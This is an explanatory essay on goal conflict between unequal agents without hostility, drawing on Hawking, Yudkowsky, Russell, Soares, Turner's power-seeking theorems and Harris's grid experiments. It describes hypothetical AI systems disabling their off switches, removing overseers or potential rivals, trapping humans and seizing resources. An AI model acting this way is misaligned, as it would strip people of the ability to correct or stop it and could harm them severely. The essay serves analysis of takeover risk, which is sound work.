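# Why goals conflict between agents of unequal power without hostility

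## What does it mean for goals to conflict without hostility?

Two parties can come into conflict because they want incompatible things from the same world, even if neither wishes the other ill. If one is far stronger, the weaker may lose everything. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have relied heavily on this idea. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces a well-known illustration from the physicist Stephen Hawking's 2015 answers to Reddit users. Hawking asked his reader to imagine running a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. The person in charge does not hate ants or step on them out of malice, but the ants still drown when the water rises.

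Hawking was replying to a teacher whose classes kept having what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher argued that software has no motives or evil morality and only optimises a function people wrote, and that the real danger is the ordinary one of complex code behaving unpredictably in edge cases. Hawking agreed that the media misrepresent the worry as one about evil machines, but he was concerned about systems that work as planned, as the dam in his example does, rather than about malfunctions. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote, meaning that a system very good at reaching its goals is trouble for people whose goals differ.

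Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), had already made the point more bluntly in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky (2008) described an AI that neither hates nor loves you, and added that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He was arguing against the picture of a hostile machine that needs robot armies or blackmail to get its way. He traced that picture to anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in things that are not human, which is where the chapter, already in draft by 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006), begins. He cites an experiment by Barrett and Keil in which people heard stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth, and still pictured it in strongly human terms.

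Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) later called this idea "Indifference, Not Malice" in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the idea of machines coming to resent their low status, as primates might, belonged to science fiction. They were concerned instead with the scarce resources that humans need to survive.

### Agents, objectives and power

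An *agent* here is anything that chooses actions according to how well they serve an objective, such as a company or a fox. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tend to reserve the word for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, though they concede that the boundary is not always clear.

An agent's *objective*, or goal, is what its choices tend to bring about, whether or not it feels any desire. A machine's objective is easy to misidentify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the criterion developers used in training, the instruction a user gives, and the objective that best describes how the system behaves once deployed. These can differ. Training a system with a reward does not establish that the system pursues that reward afterwards, so the definition above is based on behaviour.

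*Power* is the ability to get what one wants across many possible goals, including against resistance. Money is a source of power because it serves almost any purpose, unlike the key to a single locker. Turner and colleagues defined power mathematically in 2021. As Sienicki and Sienicki describe the definition, an agent's power is the future value it could attain, averaged over a specified range of reward functions. An agent can gain power in this sense without becoming better able to achieve some particular goal.

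An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants only because it helps with something else. The dam builder wants the water to rise because rising water turns turbines. If the builder could get the same electricity another way at the same cost, they would no longer want to flood the land. Asking whether a want would disappear given such an alternative is a good practical test of whether it is instrumental.

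### Goal conflict and open conflict

Two agents have a *goal conflict* when their objectives cannot both be fully achieved, whether or not either acts against the other. *Open conflict* is wasteful action against another agent, such as fighting, sabotage or seizure, that forgoes possible joint gains.

Suppose two farmers draw water from a river that yields 100 units, and each could use all of it. Their goals conflict from the start. They may settle the conflict by splitting the water 50–50 or 75–25. But suppose they wreck each other's pumps instead, and 20 units run off unused, leaving the stronger farmer with 60 and the weaker with 20. Both would have been better off with a peaceful 75–25 split.

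Economists describe the difference with the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Every split that uses all the water lies on the frontier, and wrecking the pumps moves the farmers off it. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a "mixed-motive" setting, where the parties' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed. They acknowledge that this is broader than common usage. It includes wars and lawsuits, but also a fishery that everyone overfishes though nobody has attacked anybody. Open conflict, as defined above, covers only those cases in which one agent acts against another.

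If the builder has chosen the best site and cares only about electricity, any change that helped the ants would leave the builder with less electricity. Flooding the anthill is therefore on the Pareto frontier, as a 100–0 split of the river would be. Because nothing is wasted, no conflict has occurred by Hammond and colleagues' definition, even though the ants are dead. Their definition identifies waste, which is what a theory of failed cooperation needs, but an efficient outcome can still destroy the weaker party.

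### Hostility, indifference and concern

A single number can express how an agent regards another. Write the agent's overall valuation of an outcome as

U = u(own objective) + λ · u(other's welfare)

where λ (lambda) is the *concern weight*: how much the agent values the other's welfare relative to its own objective. *Hostility* is a negative λ, so that the other's loss counts as a gain in itself. *Indifference* is a λ of zero. With a positive λ the agent has some concern for the other.

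Suppose the best dam site is worth 100 to the builder, and a second site, which leaves the anthill dry, is worth 97. The ants' welfare is 10 if they live and 0 if they drown, and the builder gives it a weight of λ. Flooding the ants gives U = 100 and sparing them gives U = 97 + 10λ, so the builder moves the dam only if λ is greater than 0.3.

Two variations help separate the attitudes. In the first, the dry site is as good as the other site, so the builder loses nothing by sparing the anthill. In the second, the anthill sits on a ridge above the waterline, and the builder would have to give up 3 units to destroy it.

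| Concern weight | Sparing the ants costs 3 | Sparing the ants is free | Destroying the ants costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = −0.5 (hostile) | floods them | floods them | destroys them |
| λ = 0 (indifferent) | floods them | either site will do | leaves them alone |
| λ = 0.1 (slight concern) | floods them | spares them | leaves them alone |
| λ = 0.5 (more concern) | spares them | spares them | leaves them alone |

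In Hawking's example, a hydroelectric project will flood an anthill. If sparing the ants would set the project back, a builder who hates ants, one who is indifferent to them, and one who cares about them slightly will all flood it. If the anthill were instead on a ridge above the water, only the hater would destroy it, because only a hostile agent spends effort on harm that brings it nothing else. An indifferent agent does harm when the harm is useful or comes with something useful, and otherwise leaves the other agent alone.

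Yudkowsky later restated this idea in economic terms. In the version quoted by Caplan (2016), an economist replying to him, an AI that cares only about making paperclips need not hate you, but leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, which is whatever it could have made from your atoms. In the dam example, sparing the ants has an opportunity cost of 3, and an agent with a λ of zero will not give up even that much to spare them.

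The formula is a simplification. The size of λ depends on the units, so scoring the ants' welfare out of 100 instead of 10 would lower the threshold from 0.3 to 0.03 without changing the sign of λ. It also doesn't cover an agent that refuses certain acts whatever the benefit, because such a refusal removes an option rather than lowering its score. Kind treatment doesn't prove that λ is positive, since a builder might protect the ants only because their tunnels drain the dam's embankment. How large λ must be to protect anyone is a separate question, as is what we assume by comparing the weaker side to ants.

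### Four hard cases

A driver reads a message at the wheel and hits a pedestrian. As with the anthill, there was no hostility, but here the goals didn't conflict either. The driver wanted to get home, the pedestrian wanted to cross the road, and both could have fully achieved their goals. The accident happened because the driver wasn't paying attention, and the driver may even have cared a good deal about pedestrians. Sienicki and Sienicki draw a similar distinction between harm from poor execution and harm from successful optimisation, and Hawking's dam is plainly an example of the second. The distinction is less clear if the driver knew the risk and took it to save half a minute, since that choice is evidence about λ.

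A firm that sets out to take a rival's customers has a goal conflict with it, because the two cannot both hold the whole market. The firm may celebrate when the rival closes, but it would have little reason to if the customers had all gone to a third company. So λ is zero and the rival's loss is an instrumental goal. The rivalry is also not open conflict while the firms compete on price and quality. Hammond and colleagues count markets among the settings where the failure is too much cooperation between competitors. The ridge test needs care here, because a firm that sells at a loss to drive out a rival looks as though it is paying to do harm, but it may expect to charge higher prices afterwards. The harm shows hostility only if it brings the firm neither immediate nor later benefit.

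The soldier who bears no hatred is a harder case than the builder, because he means to kill, while the builder would be just as content if the ants had moved away last week. But the soldier can intend to kill his enemy without valuing the death itself. He wants to take the hill or stay alive, and killing is a means to that. If the enemy drops his rifle and surrenders, the soldier no longer has that reason to shoot, and shooting anyway is evidence of a negative λ. War is also open conflict in the full sense, unlike flooding the anthill, so people can carry out open conflict without hostility.

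A fox gains nothing from a rabbit's suffering and would eat a rabbit that was already dead. It fits Yudkowsky's sentence better than the dam does, because the fox needs the rabbit's body, while the ants are only in the way. A fox in a henhouse may kill far more birds than it can eat, probably because its hunting routine does not switch off, though on the ridge test this looks like hatred of hens. Conduct is evidence about λ, but it can mislead when an agent acts from habit without weighing outcomes.

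### The objection about the wish to dominate

Some prominent scientists think the worry rests on a confusion about intelligence. The introductory note to *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, by the psychologist Steven Pinker, quotes his complaint that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He thinks despots and killers exist because natural selection shaped certain circuits in one species of primate. In a passage in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls it a fallacy to think that intelligence implies a will to power, since the two traits merely happen to occur together in humans.

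Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued similarly in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never had to evolve, and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. According to the newsletter Turing Post, they also held that intelligence supplies the means to a goal, not the goal itself.

Most people on the other side accept nearly all of this. If intelligence supplies no goals, it supplies neither malice nor kindness. Caplan, a sceptic about the larger argument, readily granted that AIs are not "automatically nice". In the 2015 session, a biologist suggested to Hawking that species compete because selection has built them to reproduce, and that an AI would have no such interest. Hawking agreed that a designed system could have any goals, but said, following the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that a very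 intelligent one would probably come to seek survival and resources as steps towards whatever goal it had.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a toy problem in a 2019 exchange, collected as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. An agent gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human nearby has a small chance of switching it off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the set-up includes no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

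Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the agent has a probability p of being switched off. Leaving the human alone yields 1 − p on average and pressing the button yields 1, so the agent does better by pressing whenever p is above zero. Russell's "necessarily" depends on pressing having no downside for the agent. If pressing subtracts c from the agent's payoff and lowers the human's welfare by h, which the agent weights by λ, the agent presses only when p is greater than c + λh. In Russell's example, c and λ are both zero.

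So the argument doesn't require a wish to dominate, but it does require some motive, and Yudkowsky himself warned against leaving that out. LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy* quotes his parody of a futurist who reasons that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. Anyone who predicts harm from a powerful AI has to explain why causing harm would serve its goals.

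Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, take the danger seriously but call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question, since dangerous behaviour does not imply malevolent intention. They would rather ask what objective a system pursues, what actions are open to it, and whether people can still step in. Their paper is a conceptual analysis with no new experiments, but it limits what can be assumed once hatred is set aside. Russell's agent behaves optimally by stipulation, whereas a trained system may never notice an incentive that exists in the theoretical model, or may notice it and not act on it. Even a system that does act needs the opportunity, and the safeguards around it have to fail. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, which showing that harm doesn't require hatred does not provide.

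The remaining issue is λ. Russell set it to zero in the toy problem, and Pinker doubts that anyone would build such a system in earnest. He says a system that chased one goal while oblivious to every other would be "artificially stupid", and no technologically sophisticated society would put it in charge of anything. The reply about domination does not answer this doubt, which is about what people will choose to build. But the doubt is weaker than it looks, because a system can do harm without being single-minded. The dam builder may have a family, a budget and a sincere interest in clean energy, and still drown the ants because their survival is not among the builder's goals. Definitions cannot settle whether developers can reliably include people's interests in a system's goals, with enough weight to affect what it does.

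## How does an indifferent agent come to harm others?

An agent with a concern weight of zero harms others only when the harm, or something that causes it, is useful to the agent. This can happen in three ways. Harm can be a *side effect* of something the agent does for other reasons, as when a smelter's fumes kill the trees downwind. The agent can use another party, or what that party lives on, as *material*, the way a fox eats a rabbit. Or the other party can be an obstacle or a threat, so that the agent gains from its *removal*, as when a householder poisons termites to stop them from eating the floor.

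The three cases differ in how the agent would fare if its victims had already disappeared. The smelter would run as it does now, the fox would go hungry, and the householder would not need to buy poison.

### Using someone and getting rid of someone

Moral philosophers drew similar distinctions to decide when harm is permissible. Under the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). The usual example contrasts a tactical bomber, who hits a military target and foresees that nearby civilians will die, with a terror bomber, who kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve.

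Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, restated the doctrine of double effect in terms of what the agent wants from the victim. Agency is *direct* when the agent harms people by "deliberately involving them in something in order to further his purpose", and otherwise indirect. Quinn divided direct agency into *opportunistic* agency, in which the agent benefits from the victim's presence, and *eliminative* agency, in which the agent removes a difficulty that the victim presents. The terror bomber is opportunistic because his plan needs civilians. A soldier who shoots an enemy to take a hill is eliminative because he would have preferred to find the hill empty.

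Many philosophers think it is worse to use a person (opportunistic harm) than to stop one (eliminative harm). Ross (2015), in *On Killing Threats as a Means*, denies that opportunistic killings are in general worse than eliminative ones. An indifferent agent gives no weight to either view, but the distinction helps predict what would make it stop. An agent that is using its victim stops when it finds an easier substitute. If the victim is in its way, it stops once the victim is gone, which doesn't require killing them. In Ross's example, the television gangster Tony Soprano could get rid of his neighbours by frightening them into moving or by buying their property.

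Taking land is harder to classify. Suppose you are running from a killer and a bystander is blocking the only bridge. Pushing him off looks eliminative, but Jonathan Quong, whose argument Ross is criticising, classes it as opportunistic because the bystander has a claim to the space he occupies and you are taking it for your own use. Ross doubts that a person's rights over their body extend to property in this way. For prediction, ownership matters less than the fact that you need the bridge whether or not anyone is standing on it. Similarly, the dam builder uses the valley floor as material and the ants die as a side effect, so a single project can harm in more than one way.

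### Variables left out of an objective

An indifferent agent can do serious harm through side effects. Stuart Russell (2014) observed in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

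A variable that an objective omits is at risk when it competes with something the objective includes. Suppose a delivery program minimises travel time and ignores fuel. If driving faster always saves a few seconds, the program will choose top speed however much fuel that burns, even though it has no preference for burning fuel. If speed had no effect on fuel use, the program would have no reason to push fuel use up or down.

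Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this observation into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world has L attributes, and a human prefers more of each. A constraint limits how much of everything the world can hold at once, so at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. Increasing any of these J attributes always raises the robot's score, and the robot keeps raising its score as far as the constraint allows.

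Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

How much this hurts depends on the floor. If people can live comfortably with the minimum, they may lose little, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome might not even be suboptimal. Their second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. Choose any level of human utility u, however low. Optimisation will eventually push the human below u if two things hold:

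- For every utility level, the set of states that are both feasible and at least that good for the human is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.
- At least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

The compactness condition is both necessary and sufficient for the general guarantee. Under some technical conditions, it holds, for example, when the human's gain from each attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Early trades can then help the human, which makes the problem easy to miss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in its objective. Overall utility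 rises at first, levels off and then falls.

In that example, utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the system splits everything equally between revenue and engagement, each reaches about 7.1 and the total is about 14. The system has improved both attributes it measures but left people worse off than they could have been.

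The forum essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that an agent is likely to set variables to extreme values only when it knows its environment perfectly. An uncertain agent may well avoid extremes, but only where they could damage its own objective. A driver program unsure whether top speed will wreck the engine slows down to protect the engine, which might also protect pedestrians, but only by luck.

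The model covers only a robot that never has enough of what it wants, and in the basic version nobody can correct it. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the human revise the objective at regular intervals, the human can benefit, provided the robot does not waste resources or change the world faster than the human can react. The robot must also not interfere with the revisions, but an agent that gains by removing its overseer would interfere with them.

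### A hundred units of land

How much an indifferent agent harms a weaker one depends heavily on the shape of the stronger agent's objective. Suppose a strong agent and a weak one share 100 units of land. The strong agent takes x units, and the weak one lives on the rest. The strong agent is indifferent to the weak one, which cannot stop it.

The strong agent can have one of three objectives. With constant returns, it gets a value of x from x units of land. With diminishing returns, it gets the square root of x, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. With a satisfiable goal, it gets a value of x up to 40 units and no additional value beyond that. The table shows how much land is left for the weaker side, first when taking land subtracts nothing from the strong agent's value and then when each unit taken subtracts 0.1.

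| Strong agent's returns | Land left if taking is free | Land left if each unit costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Diminishing | 0 | 75 |
| Satisfied at 40 units | 60, if it takes only what it needs | 60 |

Diminishing returns alone do not protect the weaker side. The hundredth unit of land adds only about 0.05 to the strong agent's score, but the agent still takes it if doing so has no downside. If taking each unit also subtracts 0.1 from its score, the agent stops at 25 units, where the gain from a little more land has fallen to exactly 0.1. The weaker side keeps the other 75 units because taking any of them would lower the strong agent's score.

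That protection depends on the gap in power. Suppose the strong agent develops better machines and the cost of taking a unit falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The agent is no greedier or less kind than before, but it now takes all 100 units because the land it used to leave alone is worth the lower cost.

Even the agent that needs only 40 units may take more to be sure of having enough. Suppose it needs 40 *working* units, and each unit has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. If it holds exactly 40, there is about a 1.5 per cent chance that they all work. With 50, it has about a 99 per cent chance of having enough, and every further unit raises that chance slightly. If land is free and the agent wants to be as certain as possible, it takes everything. If it accepts 99 per cent, it takes 50 and leaves 50.

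An indifferent agent may also spoil land it does not take. Suppose there are 100 units of land, and runoff from each unit the agent uses ruins one neighbouring unit. If the agent stops at 40 units, it ruins another 40 and leaves only 20 that anyone else can farm. Wanting a limited amount of land reduces how much the agent takes, but the side effects depend on how it uses that land.

### Energy, the Sun and possible rivals

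In 2023 Nate Soares, an AI researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this kind of reasoning to a very capable AI. He wanted to explain why an AI that was indifferent to life would destroy it, when it could apparently pursue its goals elsewhere. He assumed that the AI's goals have nothing to do with human welfare and that more resources would help it achieve them. He then gave several reasons to expect the AI to destroy life, each of which he thought sufficient.

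He argued that an AI could harvest living things for the energy they contain. He recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warned that he had not checked the figure for years. To the reply that the rest of the universe holds far more energy, he answered that the AI can harvest both, so the biosphere is worth harvesting if it yields more energy than it takes to collect. This is the material route, which Yudkowsky had in mind in his remark about atoms.

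Even if the figure is right, the energy gained would be modest. By Soares's numbers, a perfectly efficient collector would match the energy from burning the biosphere in ten days. He thought the early boost might still be worthwhile, because an AI that expanded sooner could reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. That reason applies only to an AI that has plans on that scale and for which an extra ten days' worth of energy at the start justifies the effort of collecting it.

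An indifferent agent can also harm people by taking a distant resource they depend on. An AI that wanted a great deal of energy might surround the Sun with collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere, or take the Sun apart. Earth would then freeze, and people would die as a side effect, even though the AI did not need their bodies or any particular forest.

Soares also argued that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans, could have reason to remove people to prevent rivals. People who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a match for the first even if humanity alone may not be. Soares thought it would be easier for the first AI to take people apart than to watch them all closely enough to stop them, especially while they tried to evade the monitoring.

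Critics replied that a superintelligence would be much better than people at building further superintelligences, so the rivals it should worry about are its own successors. That weakens the argument without defeating it, since an AI may have more than one potential rival. A bigger gap is the step from preventing people from building an AI to killing them. As with Soprano's neighbours, removal can stop short of death. If building a rival requires advanced chips and large data centres, seizing those might be enough. Soares's conclusion requires that extermination be cheaper or more reliable than disarmament, and he asserts this more than he demonstrates it. (Whether fear of a later shift in power can wreck a bargain is a separate question.)

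Soares also acknowledged that his argument does not by itself show that people will probably die. That conclusion requires showing that the AI will not care about them at all.

### The coffee robot's off switch

An indifferent agent can have a reason to remove a human near its off switch, not only a rival superintelligence. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell gave the example of a robot whose purpose is to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is dead. He thought the robot would have a strong incentive for disabling its off switch "or even exterminating anyone who might interfere with its mission".

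The strength of the incentive depends on how likely the robot is to be switched off and how much it loses by disabling the switch. If disabling the switch involves a loss equal to 5 per cent of the coffee's value, then by the earlier formula an indifferent robot does it only when its chance of being switched off is above 5 per cent. If that chance is 0.1 per cent in each minute, it comes to about 0.5 per cent over a five-minute errand, so the robot should ignore the switch and get the coffee. Over a task of a thousand minutes it comes to about 63 per cent, far above the threshold, so the robot does better by disabling the switch.

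As a remedy, Russell proposes a machine whose only purpose is to give people what they want, but which is uncertain what that is. The Future of Life Institute describes a model in which he and his colleagues compared two robots. One has a fixed objective and disables its off switch. The other is uncertain about its objective and accepts being switched off, because a human's decision to stop it is evidence that its plan was bad.

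For example, suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 2. If the human knows whether the plan is good and can stop it when it is bad, the expected value is 6, so the robot benefits from leaving its off switch alone. It benefits because it is trying to serve the human. For an indifferent robot, the human's wish to stop it is no evidence of whether the plan serves the robot's own goal, so the switch is only a way for the robot to fail.

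### Which routes survive the objections

Some goals can be fully satisfied, and an agent with such a goal need not take everything, so it has little reason to use up the biosphere and the Sun. It can still harm others through side effects, as the runoff shows, though on a smaller scale. Limiting the goal does the least to weaken an agent's reason to remove others who might interfere. Even a robot with a goal as limited as fetching a cup of coffee may have a reason to deal with anyone who could interrupt it, and the agent with 40 units of land has a reason to stop others from taking them back.

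A short deadline gives an agent less reason to remove others or take on the largest projects, but it does not prevent ordinary pollution or the use of whatever is close at hand. An agent that must finish by this afternoon has no use for a Dyson sphere and little reason to fear an AI that people might build next year. It may not even bother to protect itself from being switched off. But it may find stored energy more attractive, since it cannot wait ten days for the sunlight, and it has less reason to avoid side effects that will appear after it has finished.

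Soares argues that an AI with access to resources elsewhere would still take Earth's because it can harvest both, but this is right only if it has equipment to spare. Suppose a machine can collect 5 units of energy an hour from a forest or 50 from an asteroid. While machines are scarce, each hour spent in the forest forgoes 45 units, so the agent should leave the forest alone. Once it has more machines than asteroid sites, it should use the spare ones in the forest if they collect more energy than they use. Better resources elsewhere therefore delay the harm from taking materials, and prevent it only if the agent stops expanding. Moving industry off Earth would also reduce local side effects, though it wouldn't help if the industry blocked the Sun. It wouldn't weaken the agent's reason to remove people, because they could still switch off a machine or build a rival.

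Objections based on physical limits are strongest against Soares's more spectacular examples. Some critics doubt that anything, however intelligent, could take living bodies apart efficiently enough to make the material worth having. Others ask where an AI would find enough matter to enclose the Sun. If extracting a resource uses more resources than it yields, an indifferent agent has no reason to extract it. Ordinary side effects remain possible, because flooding a valley or poisoning a river takes no new technology. Removal also remains possible, since disabling something is usually much easier than turning it into something useful, but it requires enough power to succeed. An early system that attacked people and lost would have done worse by its own objective than one that left them alone.

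## Do unrelated goals make agents competitors?

A machine that makes paperclips needs electricity, and so does one that searches for cancer drugs. Neither machine's goal concerns the other, but they may compete for the same power station. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that such overlaps are common because agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means.

Steve Omohundro set out the argument in 2008, and Hawking drew on it when he said that a very intelligent AI would probably seek survival and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He held, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He also held that certain instrumental goals would help an agent across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably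 pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists his examples: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

Agents that want the same means are not always competitors. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) includes information among the commonly proposed examples of means useful for many different goals, and two agents can both know tomorrow's weather. Wanting the same means causes a goal conflict only if the means can run out, as oil does, or if one agent can get in the other's way.

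### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of the claim into mathematics. Their agent lives in a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between states, and a reward for each state. They define the agent's POWER at a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

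R is a reward function, which stands for one possible goal. V(s) is the most reward an agent with that goal can expect from s onwards. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The formula subtracts R(s) to leave out the reward for where the agent already is. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

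Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a single state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If it can move to either of two states and stay there, it picks the better one, and its POWER is 2/3. With nine such states, its POWER is 9/10. Having more options makes it more likely that one of them suits whatever goal the agent has, without making the agent greedier.

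The theorems describe what is best for "most" goals, and Turner and colleagues count goals by shuffling rewards among states. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up in room A, in room B or shut down. The three outcomes are worth 3, 1 and 0, which can be assigned in six ways. Shutdown is worth 3 in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. With ten rooms, staying on is best in ten out of every eleven shuffles. In general, if one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another, the larger set offers the better outcome in at least as many shuffles as the smaller does.

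Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If they keep the rules of movement but replace the score with other reward functions, avoiding ghosts is still the best long-run strategy under most of those functions, because Pac-Man can reach thousands of situations while alive but stays on one final screen after dying.

These results assume a finite world that the agent can fully observe, an agent that always chooses optimally, and the right symmetries between its options. Turner later extended them to many kinds of suboptimal agents. But the 2019 theorems cover only a single agent acting in its environment. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but said they did not yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking disempowers others.

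Turner has since come to doubt the results' relevance to real systems. In May 2023 he added a note to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, one of his posts on the theorems, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that real systems do not choose optimally and that a system trained with a reward need not have that reward as its goal.

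### A human and an AI on nine squares

In 2022 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, extended POWER to two agents with help from Simon Suo. One agent stood for a human and the other for a much more capable AI. He put them on a three-by-three grid. Each agent can be on any of the nine squares, including the one the other is on, so there are 81 joint states. Neither agent can block the other.

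The experiment works as follows:

1. The human agent receives a random reward function and learns the best way to act on it, while the AI agent moves about at random. This represents a person living before anyone has built a capable AI.
2. Harris freezes what the human agent has learned.
3. The AI agent receives its own reward function and learns the best response to the frozen human agent.
4. Harris repeats this over many pairs of reward functions and averages the results, which gives each agent's POWER in each of the 81 joint states.

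The frozen human represents a difference in speed. An AI that learns far faster than people do could treat them as standing still.

When both agents always shared a reward function, their POWERs were identical in every state. The human agent had slightly more POWER with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner (0.9206) than with the positions reversed (0.9139). When a more capable agent wants exactly what you want, its freedom of movement helps you more than your own does.

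When the agents' reward functions were unrelated, the correlation between their POWERs was about −0.5, so states that were good for one agent's prospects tended to be bad for the other's. The human agent did best when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner, and its POWER fell as the AI gained options. The AI's POWER hardly depended on the human's position, apparently because the AI could exploit a human that never changed its behaviour. Harris calls this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

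The agents can walk through each other, but they still compete because Harris assigns each reward to a pair of positions. The human agent's best outcome might be to stand in the top left while the AI is in the bottom right. When the AI moves, the value of every square the human could go to changes. If each agent's reward depended only on its own square, neither agent's POWER would change with the other's position, and the correlation would be exactly zero. Unrelated goals therefore produce competition here because each agent's goal depends partly on where the other is. This is a fair model of two parties whose goals involve the same land and atmosphere, but not of two parties who could each get what they want in separate places.

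Harris then looked for how much the agents' goals had to agree before the competition disappeared. He gave the agents identical rewards with some probability and unrelated rewards otherwise, so that probability is also the correlation between their rewards. The correlation between their POWERs stayed negative until the reward correlation reached about 0.2, and rose to 1 as the rewards became identical.

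At a reward correlation of 0.2, the agents have identical goals in one case out of five and unrelated goals in the other four. The 0.2 is therefore not a concern weight, and Harris did not test an agent that always gives the human's welfare a weight of 0.2. He also warns that the curve depends strongly on how he mixed the goals. Correlation is a crude measure, since two reward functions can agree over most states even when the state the AI ranks highest is the one the human ranks lowest.

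### Corridors and blocking

Harris's follow-up used a maze of 31 squares (961 joint states) and kept the agents' goals unrelated. In earlier tests with one agent, he had found that a short-sighted agent (one with a low γ) has roughly equal POWER at every junction, while a far-sighted agent has the most near the middle of the maze, where it can reach everything fairly quickly. The further ahead an agent plans, the fewer places it most wants to be, which suggests that several far-sighted agents might compete for them.

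The two agents in the maze were again misaligned by default. Harris then barred them from occupying the same square, so that either could block the other. This reduced the misalignment between short-sighted agents but didn't remove it, because standing next to each other restricted both agents and they did better by keeping apart.

For far-sighted agents, the same rule made the misalignment worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in the upper right. The AI's POWER was highest, and the human's was low, when the human was inside the corridor and the AI was close enough to trap it there. Harris found that this pattern appeared fairly suddenly as he increased γ. The AI would have to stand at the mouth of the corridor to keep the human in, which restricts its own movement. Harris observed that the AI did better by staying able to trap the human while keeping its own options open than by actually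 blocking the corridor. Nothing in the AI's reward made confining the human valuable in itself.

These experiments are far from showing that an AI would trap anyone. A real person who saw the AI approaching would leave the corridor, call for help or offer a deal, while the frozen agent carries on as though the AI were still wandering at random. Harris thinks the set-up suits a distant future better than the period when AI is catching up. The worlds are tiny and the goals random, and he says his conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, chosen from hundreds of runs. He did show that agents can come to compete in a model with no hostility in it, and that small changes to the environment can increase or reduce the competition.

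### Apples and beams

In an older experiment, Joel Leibo, Vinicius Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of agents on a game called Gathering, with both agents learning at once (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017). Each agent got a reward for every apple it collected. It could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other player from the game for a while. Hitting the other player brought no reward.

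The agents mostly collected apples and left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to fire much more often when apples were scarce. To see the incentive, suppose an agent can collect at most 10 apples a minute. If 40 appear each minute, removing the other agent gains it nothing and wastes the time spent aiming. If only 10 appear and the two agents would otherwise split them evenly, removing the other agent lets it collect 10 a minute instead of 5.

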